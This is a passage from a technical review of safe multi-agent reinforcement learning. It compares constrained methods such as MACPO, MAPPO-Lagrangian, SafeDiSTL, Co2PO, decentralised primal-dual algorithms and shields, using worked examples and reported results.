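Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the combined advantage is 0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to choose that action in the same situation. At $\lambda = 1$ it is $-1$, and the agent becomes less likely to choose it. Many methods take this step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which maximises

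$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(q_i A^\lambda,\; \mathrm{clip}(q_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A^\lambda\big)\big], \qquad q_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid o_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid o_i)},$$

where $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective gains nothing from making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier than before. This keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data. MAPPO is the multi-agent version of PPO, with a central critic and no cost limit.

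Fourth, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ by the same rule as before, using the measured average cost. If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 35 and the step size is 0.01, then $\lambda$ rises by 0.1. The next round starts with the new policies and the new multiplier.

After training, the agents no longer need the critics or the multiplier. Each agent keeps only a policy that takes its own observation as input, though that observation may include a lot of information. In the payload task that Zheng and colleagues use to test SafeDiSTL, for example, each robot observes the payload, every obstacle, and the positions and velocities of both other robots.

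The cost weight is hard to set well. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) examines this with CA-MAMBA, a method that learns a simulator of the task and trains the policies mostly on simulated episodes. It still adjusts the cost weight using costs from real episodes, because the simulator may predict cost inaccurately. The method rescales the reward and cost advantages so that they count equally when the cost weight is 1. On one simulated robot task with a tight limit, the learned weight rose too slowly and the team missed the limit. A fixed weight of 1 met the limit with the same reward, and a learned weight with steps ten times larger met it with less reward. In a battle scenario from the computer game StarCraft, where losing units was the cost, a weight of 5 made the agents avoid combat altogether, and they won no battles.

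### Agent-by-agent updates

When all agents update at once, their changes may do harm together even if each would help alone. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba et al., 2021) introduced two methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, in which the agents update one after another, in a new random order each round. These methods have become the usual baselines for cooperative teams with cost limits.

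Both rest on a way of splitting up the joint reward advantage. For two agents,

$$A(s, a_1, a_2) = A^1(s, a_1) + A^2(s, a_1, a_2).$$

The first term compares agent 1's action with its average behaviour while agent 2 follows its old policy. The second compares agent 2's action with its average behaviour, given agent 1's action. In the earlier two-action game, agents who choose their actions by independent fair coin tosses earn 2.75 on average. If agent 1 plays action 2, the average rises to 3, an advantage of 0.25. If agent 2 then plays action 2, the reward rises to 4, an advantage of 1. The two advantages add up to the total gain, $4 - 2.75 = 1.25$.

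Agent 2 can therefore judge its options against agent 1's new policy instead of the old one. In the exact version of the method, each agent maximises its own term minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy. An agent can always score zero by keeping its old policy, so no agent's contribution is negative and the team's expected reward can't fall.

For safety, Gu and colleagues give a bound on each agent's expected cost after all the agents have changed their policies from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

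$$J_{c_i}(\bar\pi) \;\le\; J_{c_i}(\pi) + L_{c_i}(\bar\pi_i) + \nu_i \sum_{h} D^{\max}(\pi_h, \bar\pi_h), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A^C_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L_{c_i}(\bar\pi_i)$ is the expected cost advantage of agent $i$'s new policy in the states the old joint policy visits. $D^{\max}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, in the state where the old and new policies differ most. An agent may only choose policies that keep the right-hand side within its cost limit, and it must also change its policy little enough to keep the other agents within theirs.

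From this, Gu and colleagues derive their main theorem, which states that the team's reward never falls from one round to the next and that every joint policy keeps each agent's expected cost within its limit. The theorem assumes exact advantages for all states and actions, policies that depend on the full state, and an initial joint policy that already meets the limits.

However, the cost bound misses the effect of other agents' actions, because the cost advantage $A^C_i$ measures only how agent $i$'s own action affects its cost. Suppose vehicle 1 is parked, and vehicle 2 can drive past it carefully or fast. If vehicle 2 drives fast, it sometimes hits vehicle 1, and vehicle 1 incurs a cost in the resulting state. Vehicle 1's own actions don't affect this cost, so its cost advantage is zero everywhere, and so are $L_{c_1}$ and $\nu_1$. The bound therefore implies that vehicle 1's cost can't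 rise, however vehicle 2 drives. As a result, the exact method doesn't stop vehicle 2 from driving fast more often each round until vehicle 1 exceeds its cost limit.

The proof uses the cost advantage of agent $i$'s action where it should use the cost advantage of the joint action. The two are equal only if the other agents keep their old policies. A correct bound would add up each agent's effect on the cost in turn, as the method already does for reward. Without this, the theorem's guarantee of safety in every round does not hold in general.

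The exact method would also be very slow. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 39,600. If the largest cost advantage is 1 and an agent has 1 unit of cost to spare, the divergences of all the agents can add up to at most about 0.000025. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could then raise the probability of one of them to only about 50.4 per cent.

### The neural-network versions

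MACPO replaces the exact calculation with approximations. It limits the average divergence over sampled states instead of the maximum, estimates the advantages with critics, and treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters. It also drops the penalty terms from the cost check, and its policies take observations as input instead of the full state. If an update still exceeds the cost limit, a recovery step changes the policy only to reduce cost.

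Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2023), report that MACPO's updates often break the constraint, and that the recovery steps sometimes undo progress and waste data. Their alternative first computes an ideal new policy for each agent, with action probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s)\, \exp\!\big((A^R - \lambda A^C)/\tau\big),$$

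where $\tau$ controls how strongly the policy favours good actions. It then trains the network to imitate that policy. This avoids MACPO's most expensive calculations, but Zhao and colleagues claim only an approximate bound on the worst violation.

MAPPO-Lagrangian takes clipped PPO steps and gives each agent its own multipliers. Its published pseudocode resets these to zero at the start of every agent's turn, whereas the multiplier in the typical round above keeps its adjustments from earlier violations. Gu and colleagues took five gradient steps per turn and acknowledge that this can be too few early in training. In a later review, Gu and colleagues state that MAPPO-Lagrangian needs less computation than MACPO on most hard tasks but does not guarantee that hard constraints are met.

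To test both methods, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots whose body parts belong to different agents. In the ant tasks, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends within 1.8 metres of a wall or toppled over. A companion benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, uses robot arms. Over five training runs per task, average costs under both methods fell to zero or nearly zero, while three methods without limits kept violating the constraints. One of these, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the safe methods on every task. The safe methods started from unsafe policies, so the theorem's conditions did not hold, but they met the limits on average by the end of training. Since costs can't be negative, an average near zero means that violations were rare or brief.

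Later comparisons are less favourable to MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Shmueli and Shperberg gave both methods and CA-MAMBA the same number of interactions with the environment. On robot tasks with a speed limit, all three finished within the limit on average, and CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as the other two. In StarCraft battles, no method met a limit of zero casualties. CA-MAMBA met 5 of the 12 looser limits, and the stronger of the other two needed ten times as many interactions to match that. All these limits apply only to average cost.

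### One limit for the team or one for each agent?

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian give each agent its own limits. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety in a cooperative team is a property of the whole team, since a collision between two agents can make the team fail. The paper compares a single team limit that has one multiplier with individual limits that each have their own multiplier and equal the team limit divided by the number of agents.

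A team limit is more flexible than individual limits. Suppose two robots have a combined cost limit of 20. If one works in a crowded area and incurs 15 while the other incurs 3, they meet the team limit, but the first would break an individual limit of 10. However, a team limit doesn't restrict how much of the danger falls on one member.

Aydeniz and colleagues tested both kinds of limit with E2C, a Lagrangian version of MAPPO that also rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar observations. Cost limits can make agents so cautious that they never discover how to do the task, and the extra reward counteracts this. In one task, rovers must avoid collisions while three or four gather at the same point. Both versions of E2C had about half the cost of unconstrained MAPPO and earned similar rewards. The team limit did better as the number of rovers grew. In two of three smaller games against a learning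 opponent, the kind of limit made little difference.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because the cost critic used information from all agents with a team limit, while each critic used only local information with individual limits. Better cost estimates could therefore explain some of the improvement. The results are also averages over ten training runs, smoothed over a hundred episodes, so they can't show whether every run or episode met its limit. The bound Aydeniz and colleagues give for team costs has the same gap as MACPO's, because it includes the direct effect of only one agent's change when several agents change.

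### Dividing the blame for a violation

Zheng and colleagues divide a team's cost according to influence in two steps. SafeDiSTL first tracks the worst violation so far in the episode and gives the team a cost equal to any increase in that maximum. If a payload overlaps an obstacle by 1, 3 and then 2 centimetres, the costs are 1, 2 and 0, which add up to the worst overlap of 3.

Next, the algorithm differentiates through the simulator to calculate how sensitive the episode's safety margin is to each agent's action, including effects that appear only later. An agent's share of the charge is its sensitivity divided by the total for all agents at that step. Suppose three robots have shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent of a charge of 2. SafeDiSTL multiplies each share by the number of agents, so the robots receive costs of 4.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the average remains 2. Each robot's policy update uses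 its own cost, while the multiplier update uses the undivided team cost. The division therefore changes what each agent learns without changing the team's cost limit.

The sensitivities measure the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. A robot that could push the payload clear of an obstacle may receive as large a share as one pushing the payload into it.

The table adds the constrained baselines to the results for the task with one obstacle. In the navigation task, four agents must reach a common destination while staying close enough to communicate. The figures are percentages of test episodes, averaged over six training runs. "Equal shares" is a version of SafeDiSTL that assigns the same cost to every agent.

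| Method | Payload: reached goal | Payload: no contact | Payload: both | Navigation: reached goal | Navigation: stayed connected | Navigation: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 51.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 31.3 | 4.4 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 74.4 | 0.2 | 54.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 | 71.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |

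SafeDiSTL was both safe and successful more often than any other method, but no method satisfied the constraint in every episode. SafeDiSTL's reward was also close to MAPPO's. In the payload task, SafeDiSTL earned 126, compared with 134 for MAPPO and 105 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. In navigation, the rewards were 125, 130 and 114, respectively.

The third task was a traffic network in which six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a central area. Compared with MAPPO, SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips, and the centre was over capacity for 0.3 per cent as long. MACPO kept the centre within capacity throughout but completed only 48 per cent as many trips.

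The version with equal shares is the most direct test of dividing the blame, because MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian differ from SafeDiSTL in other ways too, such as training a separate network for each agent instead of one for all. With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's unequal shares let it reach the goal in 42 per cent of episodes, while the version with equal shares almost never did. Unequal shares don't always improve safety, though. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL avoided contact in only 17 per cent of episodes, compared with 62 per cent for the version with equal shares, but that version never reached the goal. In the traffic task, equal shares allowed more trips than SafeDiSTL (79 per cent of MAPPO's) with only slightly more time over capacity.

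### Warning teammates before a violation

Lagrangian methods react to costs that have already occurred. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) adds a network that estimates the probability that an agent will incur a cost above a threshold within the next few steps. If the estimate is high enough, the agent writes a message to a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, an encoding of what it intends to do, a signal about yielding and the predicted risk. Before acting, each agent reads up to three messages from teammates in similar states. The agents still choose their own actions, but they need the blackboard even after training.

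Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on seven tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. Its companion library, SafePO, supplies the standard baselines. They trained each method three times per task, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In four of the tasks, the agents control parts of one running robot, and speeding incurs a cost. The labels give the number of agents and the number of joints each one controls.

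| Task | Final reward, Co2PO / MAPPO-Lagrangian | Final average cost | Evaluation episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2×3 | 2,018 / 1,882 | 15.2 / 1.1 | 30% / 0% |
| Ant, 2×4 | 1,330 / 1,038 | 13.8 / 1.4 | 45% / 0% |
| Ant, 4×2 | 1,308 / 1,253 | 11.3 / 1.5 | 42% / 0% |
| HalfCheetah, 6×1 | 1,829 / 1,754 | 8.9 / 2.2 | 29% / 0% |

Both methods met the limit on average, but 29 to 45 per cent of Co2PO's evaluation episodes exceeded it. Some of these episodes may come from early in training, because the violation rate isn't defined as covering only the final policies. Patel and Truong accept early violations in exchange for faster learning, so the method can't be used where training itself has to be safe.

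Co2PO's higher reward may also be partly due to tuning. MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at 0.78, compared with 0.1 for Co2PO's, and its step size was fifty times smaller. A multiplier that starts high and barely changes would explain why MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was less than a tenth of the limit.

The three remaining tasks require agents to reach goals in a shared space. In the easiest, every method had zero cost, including those without a limit, so the task provides no evidence about safety. In the other two, no method met the limit even on average. Co2PO's costs were about 79 and 71, and every evaluation episode exceeded the limit.

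### Do central critics hide what the agents can't observe?

A central critic can use information that the agents never have when they act. Suppose a robot reaches a blind corner, and half the time another robot is coming. Going gives a reward of 1, but also a cost of 1 if the other robot is coming. The central cost critic is given the other robot's position, but the first robot's observation is the same whether or not the other robot is there. The first robot therefore can't learn to go only when the way is clear, however accurate the critic is.

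With a limit of 0.1 on expected cost, the robot can go only 20 per cent of the time, for a reward of 0.2. If it could detect the other robot, it could always go when the way is clear and go 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. The expected cost would still be 0.1, but the reward would be 0.6.

So the objection is right about performance, and it also applies to MACPO's theorem, which assumes policies that depend on the full state. It is weaker as a criticism of the limit on average cost. During training, the agents collect data by acting on their own observations, so the measured cost already includes the mistakes they make because they lack information. Training adjusts the multiplier according to that measured cost, regardless of what a better-informed team could have achieved.

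The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. When Patel and Truong removed the blackboard from Co2PO, the best reward among checkpoints within the cost limit fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one HalfCheetah task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on an Ant task. The final average cost still stayed within the limit. Shmueli and Shperberg also found that acting without messages can reduce reward on robot tasks. SafeDiSTL's payload task is a weak test of the objection because each robot observes nearly everything that matters.

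Hidden information becomes a safety problem when conditions change after training. If another robot is coming 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, the policy of going 20 per cent of the time has an expected cost of 0.16, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. The robot can't detect the change from its observation, and there is no longer a multiplier to correct its policy.

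## Can a team learn safely without a central trainer?

A central trainer adds up every agent's cost before it adjusts the multiplier. Without one, no agent has the total. Suppose three delivery robots share a limit of 4 on their average cost, and their own costs are 2, 4 and 9. The average is 5, so the team is over its limit, but robot 1 measures only its own cost of 2, which is under 4. If each robot set its own multiplier from its own cost, the shared limit would become three individual limits of 4. Robot 1 would also fail to account for any danger it causes robot 3.

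The robots also learn at the same time, so each one's environment keeps changing. Robot 3's cost may fall from 9 to 6 because robot 1 now takes a different route. Robot 3 can't distinguish this from an improvement in its own policy.

### Agreeing on a multiplier

*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) replaces the central sum with messages between neighbours. Each agent observes the full state and, after each step, every agent's action, but sees only its own reward and cost. It keeps its own policy, critic and multiplier, and a running average $\hat G_n$ of its cost.

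At each step, an agent subtracts its priced cost from its reward and updates its critic with the result. It then averages the critic's parameters with its neighbours', so that the critics come to estimate the value for the whole team. Next, it uses its critic to improve its policy. Finally, it updates its multiplier:

$$\lambda_n \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(\sum_{m} w_{nm}\lambda_m + \beta\,(\hat G_n - b),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\text{cap}}\Big).$$

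Here $b$ is the limit on the team's average cost and $\beta$ is the step size. The weight $w_{nm}$ that agent $n$ gives to agent $m$'s multiplier is zero unless the two are neighbours or the same agent. The weights each agent gives add up to 1, and so do the weights applied to each agent's multiplier.

Suppose the three robots form a line, so that robots 1 and 3 can exchange messages only with robot 2. Robot 2 weights each of the three multipliers by 1/3. Robots 1 and 3 each weight their own multiplier by 2/3 and robot 2's by 1/3. With a step size of 0.01, one round looks like this.

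| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old multiplier | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| After averaging with neighbours | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Own cost minus the limit | −2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| New multiplier | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

A central trainer with a multiplier of 0.80 would also have moved to $0.80 + 0.01 \times (5 - 4) = 0.81$. Averaging with neighbours leaves the team's average multiplier unchanged. As long as no multiplier hits zero or the cap, the individual cost terms then move that average exactly as a central trainer would, without any robot needing the total cost.

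The robots' multipliers don't fully agree, though. If the robots' costs stayed the same, the difference between the multipliers of robots 1 and 3 would settle at 0.21, because robot 1 keeps lowering its multiplier and robot 3 keeps raising its own. With a step size of 0.001, the difference would settle at 0.021. Kahe and Kebriaei therefore let the step size shrink towards zero, and prove that the disagreement then vanishes with probability 1.

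They deal with the changing environment by making the critics learn fastest, the policies more slowly and the multipliers slowest of all, so that the slower quantities are almost fixed while the faster ones adapt. In their experiment, the step sizes at step $t$ are $t^{-0.6}$ for the critics, $t^{-0.75}$ for the policies and $t^{-0.9}$ for the multipliers. These step sizes separate slowly. After 10,000 steps the multipliers' step size is still a quarter of the policies', and after a million it is about an eighth.

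### Does the agreed multiplier enforce the limit?

Kahe and Kebriaei also claim that the common multiplier converges, and that the team meets its limit if the multiplier's final value lies strictly between zero and the cap. But they treat the remaining disagreement as negligible in their proof. The disagreement shrinks only as fast as the step size, so its effect on each update stays as large as that of the costs. Ignoring it implies that every agent's own cost must equal the limit, which is impossible in their own experiment, where the limit is 0.75 and one of the five agents always has a cost of zero. Averaging the update over all agents shows instead that the team's average cost equals the limit if the multiplier settles between zero and the cap. If it settles at the cap, the team may still be over the limit.

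The theory guarantees little about reward. Its bound on the reward gap to the best safe product policy includes the duality gap, the error from using a limited class of policies, and a term as large as the largest multiplier the dual problem could need. When rewards and costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that last term is at least 1, the full range of the objective, and more training doesn't reduce it.

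The experiment uses a market with five producers who maximise their joint profit. They can raise the price by producing less, but a constraint limits the average price. Kahe and Kebriaei report that the multipliers converged and violations stayed near zero while the objective improved. They didn't train a central version for comparison.

### What a stationary point doesn't promise

Safe Dec-PG (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier primal-dual method for agents on a network. According to Kahe and Kebriaei, its agents share policy parameters and converge to a common policy, so the method assumes the agents are interchangeable.

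Giving all agents the same policy can reduce the team's reward. At the crossing, suppose the limit on the collision probability is 0.04 and neither vehicle can tell from its observation which vehicle it is. Both must then go with the same probability $p$, and $p^2 \le 0.04$ limits $p$ to at most 0.2, so their expected total reward is at most 0.4. With different policies, one vehicle could always go and the other could go 4 per cent of the time, which meets the same limit and raises the total to 1.04.

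Chen and colleagues point out that the convergence result for Safe Dec-PG only shows that the method approaches a stationary point. At such a point, no small change in the policies improves the penalised objective, and the multiplier has either stopped changing or is held at a limit of its range. The result doesn't bound the loss in reward. In the earlier game where two agents had to match on A, B or C, matching on A is a stationary point that earns 5 instead of 20.

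A stationary point can also be unsafe. In the two-action game, if the limit on the expected cost is 1/2 and the multiplier is capped at 1.5, both agents can get stuck playing action 2. The cost is then 1, twice the limit, and the multiplier rises to its cap. An agent that switched to action 1 alone would reduce the penalty (the multiplier times the cost) by 1.5 but lose 2 in reward, so neither switches. If both switched, the penalty would fall by 1.5 and the reward by only 1. The agents stay at the unsafe policy even though the cap is well above 1, the multiplier that solves the dual problem. In this game, a cap above 2 would let the multiplier rise until an agent gained by switching alone.

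Kahe and Kebriaei exclude such cases by assuming that each multiplier leads to exactly one policy, which changes continuously with the multiplier. In the two-action game, "always 1" and "always 2" are both stable at every multiplier below 2. Kahe and Kebriaei defend the assumption with the implicit function theorem, but that theorem only describes what happens near one solution, so it doesn't rule out others elsewhere.

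### Ignoring distant agents

Observing the full state is impractical in a large network. In *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let each agent exchange information only with agents at most $\kappa$ links away. Each agent has its own constraint and multiplier, so the team doesn't have to agree on a common multiplier. An agent sends its multiplier to nearby agents, which then take the sender's safety into account when they update their policies.

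To calculate exactly how to improve its policy, agent $i$ would need to know how its actions affect every other agent's future reward and cost. Ying and colleagues simplify this calculation by having agent $i$ ignore agents more than $\kappa$ links away. For each remaining agent $j$, agent $i$ uses an estimate that $j$ makes from the states and actions of agents within $\kappa$ links of $j$, with arbitrary fixed values in place of the rest.

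The error is small if influence fades with distance. Let $M_{ij}$ be the most that agent $j$'s state and action can change the probabilities of agent $i$'s next state, and let $d(i,j)$ be the number of links between them. Ying and colleagues assume that, for every agent $i$,

$$\sum_j e^{\omega d(i,j)} M_{ij} \le \chi < \frac{2}{\gamma}$$

for some $\omega > 0$. The exponential factor makes distant influence count for more in the sum, so the sum can stay below $\chi$ only if that influence is very weak. The error in agent $i$'s policy gradient, the direction in which it changes its policy, is then at most

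$$\frac{(1+\lambda_{\max})\,M_\pi}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{2\gamma\chi M_r}{2-\gamma\chi}\cdot e^{-\omega\kappa}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest multiplier, $M_r$ is the largest reward or cost per step, and $M_\pi$ measures how strongly a policy reacts to changes in its parameters. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, influence halves with each link ($e^{-\omega} = 1/2$), and the other constants are all 1. The bound is about 16 for $\kappa = 1$, 4 for $\kappa = 3$ and 0.03 for $\kappa = 10$. The bound shrinks quickly as $\kappa$ grows, but it may be too loose to be useful unless the neighbourhood is large.

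The assumption suits wireless networks, where signals weaken with distance, but not a power grid in which one overload can cut the supply everywhere. The agents also have to exchange messages after training, because each policy takes the states of nearby agents as input.

Ying and colleagues prove that at least one round of training comes close to a stationary point, but not that the last round does. Their squared measure of the remaining distance has one part that shrinks with the number of rounds $T$ as $T^{-2/3}$ and another that scales as $e^{-2\omega\kappa}$, which more training does not reduce. When the agents learn from samples, cutting the first part to a tenth takes about 3,200 times as much data. The result has the same weakness as Safe Dec-PG's. Because the multipliers are capped, the measure can be zero at an unsafe policy whose multiplier has reached the cap.

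In one experiment, 20 pistons had to move a ball from right to left. Each piston observed its neighbours' heights, and the ball only when it was near. The team needed fewer rounds with $\kappa = 3$ than with $\kappa = 1$, but performance was comparable, which suggests that a small neighbourhood can be enough in practice. However, the constraint required each piston to visit a variety of states, so the experiment measured exploration, not the avoidance of danger.

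### Learning without a multiplier

All of these methods use multipliers, so the duality gap affects them. Chen and colleagues' decentralised primal algorithm avoids this by working on one objective at a time. It expresses each limit as a safety score that must stay above a threshold. In each round, the agents check the scores in random order. If they find one more than a tolerance $\eta$ below its threshold, they all try to raise it. Otherwise, they all try to raise the reward.

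Each agent then updates its own policy:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s) \propto \pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\, Q_i(s,a_i)\big),$$

where $Q_i(s,a_i)$ is the expected total of the chosen score or reward if agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ now and everyone otherwise follows the current policies. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent that chooses equally between actions worth 10 and 5 will choose the better one 62 per cent of the time after the update. The agents need to observe the full state and agree on the target for each round, but they don't need a central controller.

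The algorithm randomly picks one of the rounds in which the agents found no violation and returns the policy from that round. Any policy it returns therefore meets every limit to within the tolerance and the estimation error. This guarantee is stronger than the usual primal-dual guarantee, which covers only an average over rounds.

The weakness is that all agents update at once, and each assumes that the others will stay the same. Chen and colleagues measure the resulting error with the advantage gap,

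$$\zeta = \sup_{\pi, s,\mathbf{a}}\Big|A(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_i A_i(s,a_i)\Big|,$$

where $A$ is the advantage of a joint action and $A_i$ is the advantage of agent $i$'s action when the others follow their current policies. There is one such gap for the reward and one for each safety score. In the two-action game, suppose both agents always play action 1. Either would lose 1 by switching alone, so their separate advantages add up to −2. Switching together would gain them 1. The difference is 3, which is the advantage gap for the reward in this game.

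The gap is zero exactly when the value of a joint action is a sum of one term per agent. Collision costs can't be split this way. The theorem's tolerance for violations includes $2\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\zeta$ is the largest gap among the safety scores. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this term is $200\zeta$, while a safety score can never exceed 10, so the guarantee rules out no violations unless $\zeta$ is below 0.05.

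Chen and colleagues give one example in which each approach fails. In their matching game with two safety scores, the primal-dual method was unsafe in every round, while the primal algorithm came close to the best product policy and met both limits. The primal algorithm had a favourable start, since four of the five initial policies they tried already met the limits and the fifth nearly did.

In the other example, two agents must match nearly always, with a safety score of at least 1.8 out of 2, and they earn a reward only if they match on action 0. The primal-dual method finds the best policy in its first round. The primal algorithm fails if the agents' initial probabilities of playing action 0 add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Each agent then adapts to the other's current behaviour, their probabilities keep adding up to 1, and the safety score never exceeds 1. This is a special starting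 point, but others can also lead to poor results. If both agents start out mostly playing action 1, they learn to match on it, which meets the safety limit but earns a reward of about 0.006 instead of 2.

### Is a centrally trained team safer?

A fair test would train the same team on the same task with the same safety method, once with central information and once without. Ying and colleagues came closest by running centralised and decentralised variants of MAPPO-Lagrangian on two tasks with ordinary rewards and costs. They report that their own method outperformed both variants, but they don't say in the main text how the two compared.

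Other experiments change more than the training scheme. Chen and colleagues compared their two algorithms with a centralised actor-critic method on a task where two agents had to cross a small grid without colliding. All three methods met the limit within 10 rounds. The primal-dual method reached the best possible reward of −2.67 within 3 rounds and the primal algorithm reached it within 70 rounds, while the centralised method stopped at about −4.5. But the centralised method took only one gradient step per round, while the primal-dual method solved the whole penalised problem in each round. All three also used exact values instead of estimates, so the experiment didn't test whether agents can learn from local data.

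Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, trained agents without central information on StarCraft battles, simulated football and robot control, none of which had safety limits. They report that their agents matched or beat centrally trained methods such as MAPPO. The agents pass messages over several links during both training and execution, so better information during execution may explain some of the improvement.

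Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, report costs as well as rewards. Their method, SS-MARL, has central critics, but its policies use only local observations and messages from nearby agents. They compared it with a version of MACPO whose policies receive global information. In the task, each agent must reach its own goal without collisions. The limit is one collision per agent, or 3, 6 and 9 collisions for the three team sizes. They trained each method with one policy shared by all agents and also with a separate policy for each agent. The table shows averages over 100 test episodes.

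| Method | Policies | Cost with 3 / 6 / 9 agents | Reward with 3 / 6 / 9 agents | Episodes in which all agents reached their goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | shared | 2.06 / 4.11 / 7.00 | 2,606 / 4,892 / 3,622 | 100% / 93% / 3% |
| SS-MARL | separate | 3.90 / 6.49 / 8.50 | 2,469 / 3,285 / −1,472 | 100% / 38% / 0% |
| MACPO | shared | 7.72 / 23.52 / 38.20 | 1,482 / −588 / −3,832 | 87% / 0% / 0% |
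| MACPO | separate | 8.04 / 24.98 / 20.03 | 577 / −1,131 / −2,929 | 10% / 0% / 0% |

SS-MARL was safer than MACPO even though its policies had less information, so good results don't require global information during execution. The comparison doesn't show that local information is better, because the two methods also use different neural networks.

The comparison between shared and separate policies is cleaner and also relevant to decentralised training. With a shared policy, every agent's experience improves the same network. Agents that learn separately lose this benefit unless they exchange parameters, as in Safe Dec-PG. For SS-MARL, separate policies had higher costs and lower rewards than a shared policy at every team size. But sharing didn't always help MACPO, and with nine agents it nearly doubled the cost.

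## Can a shield prevent unsafe joint actions without central control?

The training methods described so far limit average cost, whereas a shield enforces a constraint at every step. It checks the agents' actions and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation. Designers build it before training from a safety specification, which defines what must never happen, and an abstract model, which lists the states that can follow each joint action.

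### Solving a safety game

Shield synthesis treats the task as a game in which the agents choose a joint action and the environment then picks any next state that the model allows. The agents win if the specification holds forever. Designers often write the specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". Software converts the specification into an automaton, a state machine that tracks events and enters a bad state when a violation occurs. Each state $x$ of the game combines a state of the model with a state of the automaton.

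The algorithm starts with the set $W_0$ of all states without a violation. It then repeatedly removes states from which the agents can't be sure of staying in the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{x \in W_k : \mathrm{Post}(x,\mathbf{a}) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some joint action } \mathbf{a}\}.$$

$\mathrm{Post}(x,\mathbf{a})$ contains every state that can follow state $x$ under joint action $\mathbf{a}$. With finitely many states, the removals eventually stop, and the remaining states form the safe set $W$. A central shield permits $\mathbf{a}$ in $x$ exactly when $\mathrm{Post}(x,\mathbf{a}) \subseteq W$.

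Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed, and a gap of 0 means a crash. At speed 2 with a gap of 1, the vehicle crashes even if it brakes to speed 1, so the first pass removes this state. At speed 3 with a gap of 3, braking leads to speed 2 with a gap of 1, so the second pass removes that state too. The shield therefore forces the vehicle to brake while a crash is still several steps away.

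If the agents start in $W$ and take only permitted actions, they never leave $W$, however they choose among those actions. The guarantee therefore covers learning as well as deployment, even for an untrained agent that acts at random. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two ways to install a shield. Pre-shielding offers the agent only permitted actions, while post-shielding lets it choose freely and replaces unsafe choices.

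The shield's guarantee holds only if its model includes every next state that can actually occur. The model needs no probabilities or rewards, and it can omit anything that doesn't affect safety. In an example from *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021), the model of two robots in a corridor tracks only the distance between them. Including next states that can't occur makes the shield more cautious but doesn't void the guarantee. However, if a robot always moves one cell per step in the model but sometimes slides two on a wet floor, the shield can approve a move that ends in a collision.

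Some tasks have no model or specification. For these, *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) proposes learning the shield, provided the agents cooperate and observe the full state. For continuous motion, barrier functions can define the safe set with a formula instead of a list of states.

### Why separate shields permit less

At the crossing, the only unsafe joint action is for both vehicles to go. A central shield therefore permits the other three joint actions. It can let either vehicle go when the other waits, because it receives both choices before the vehicles move.

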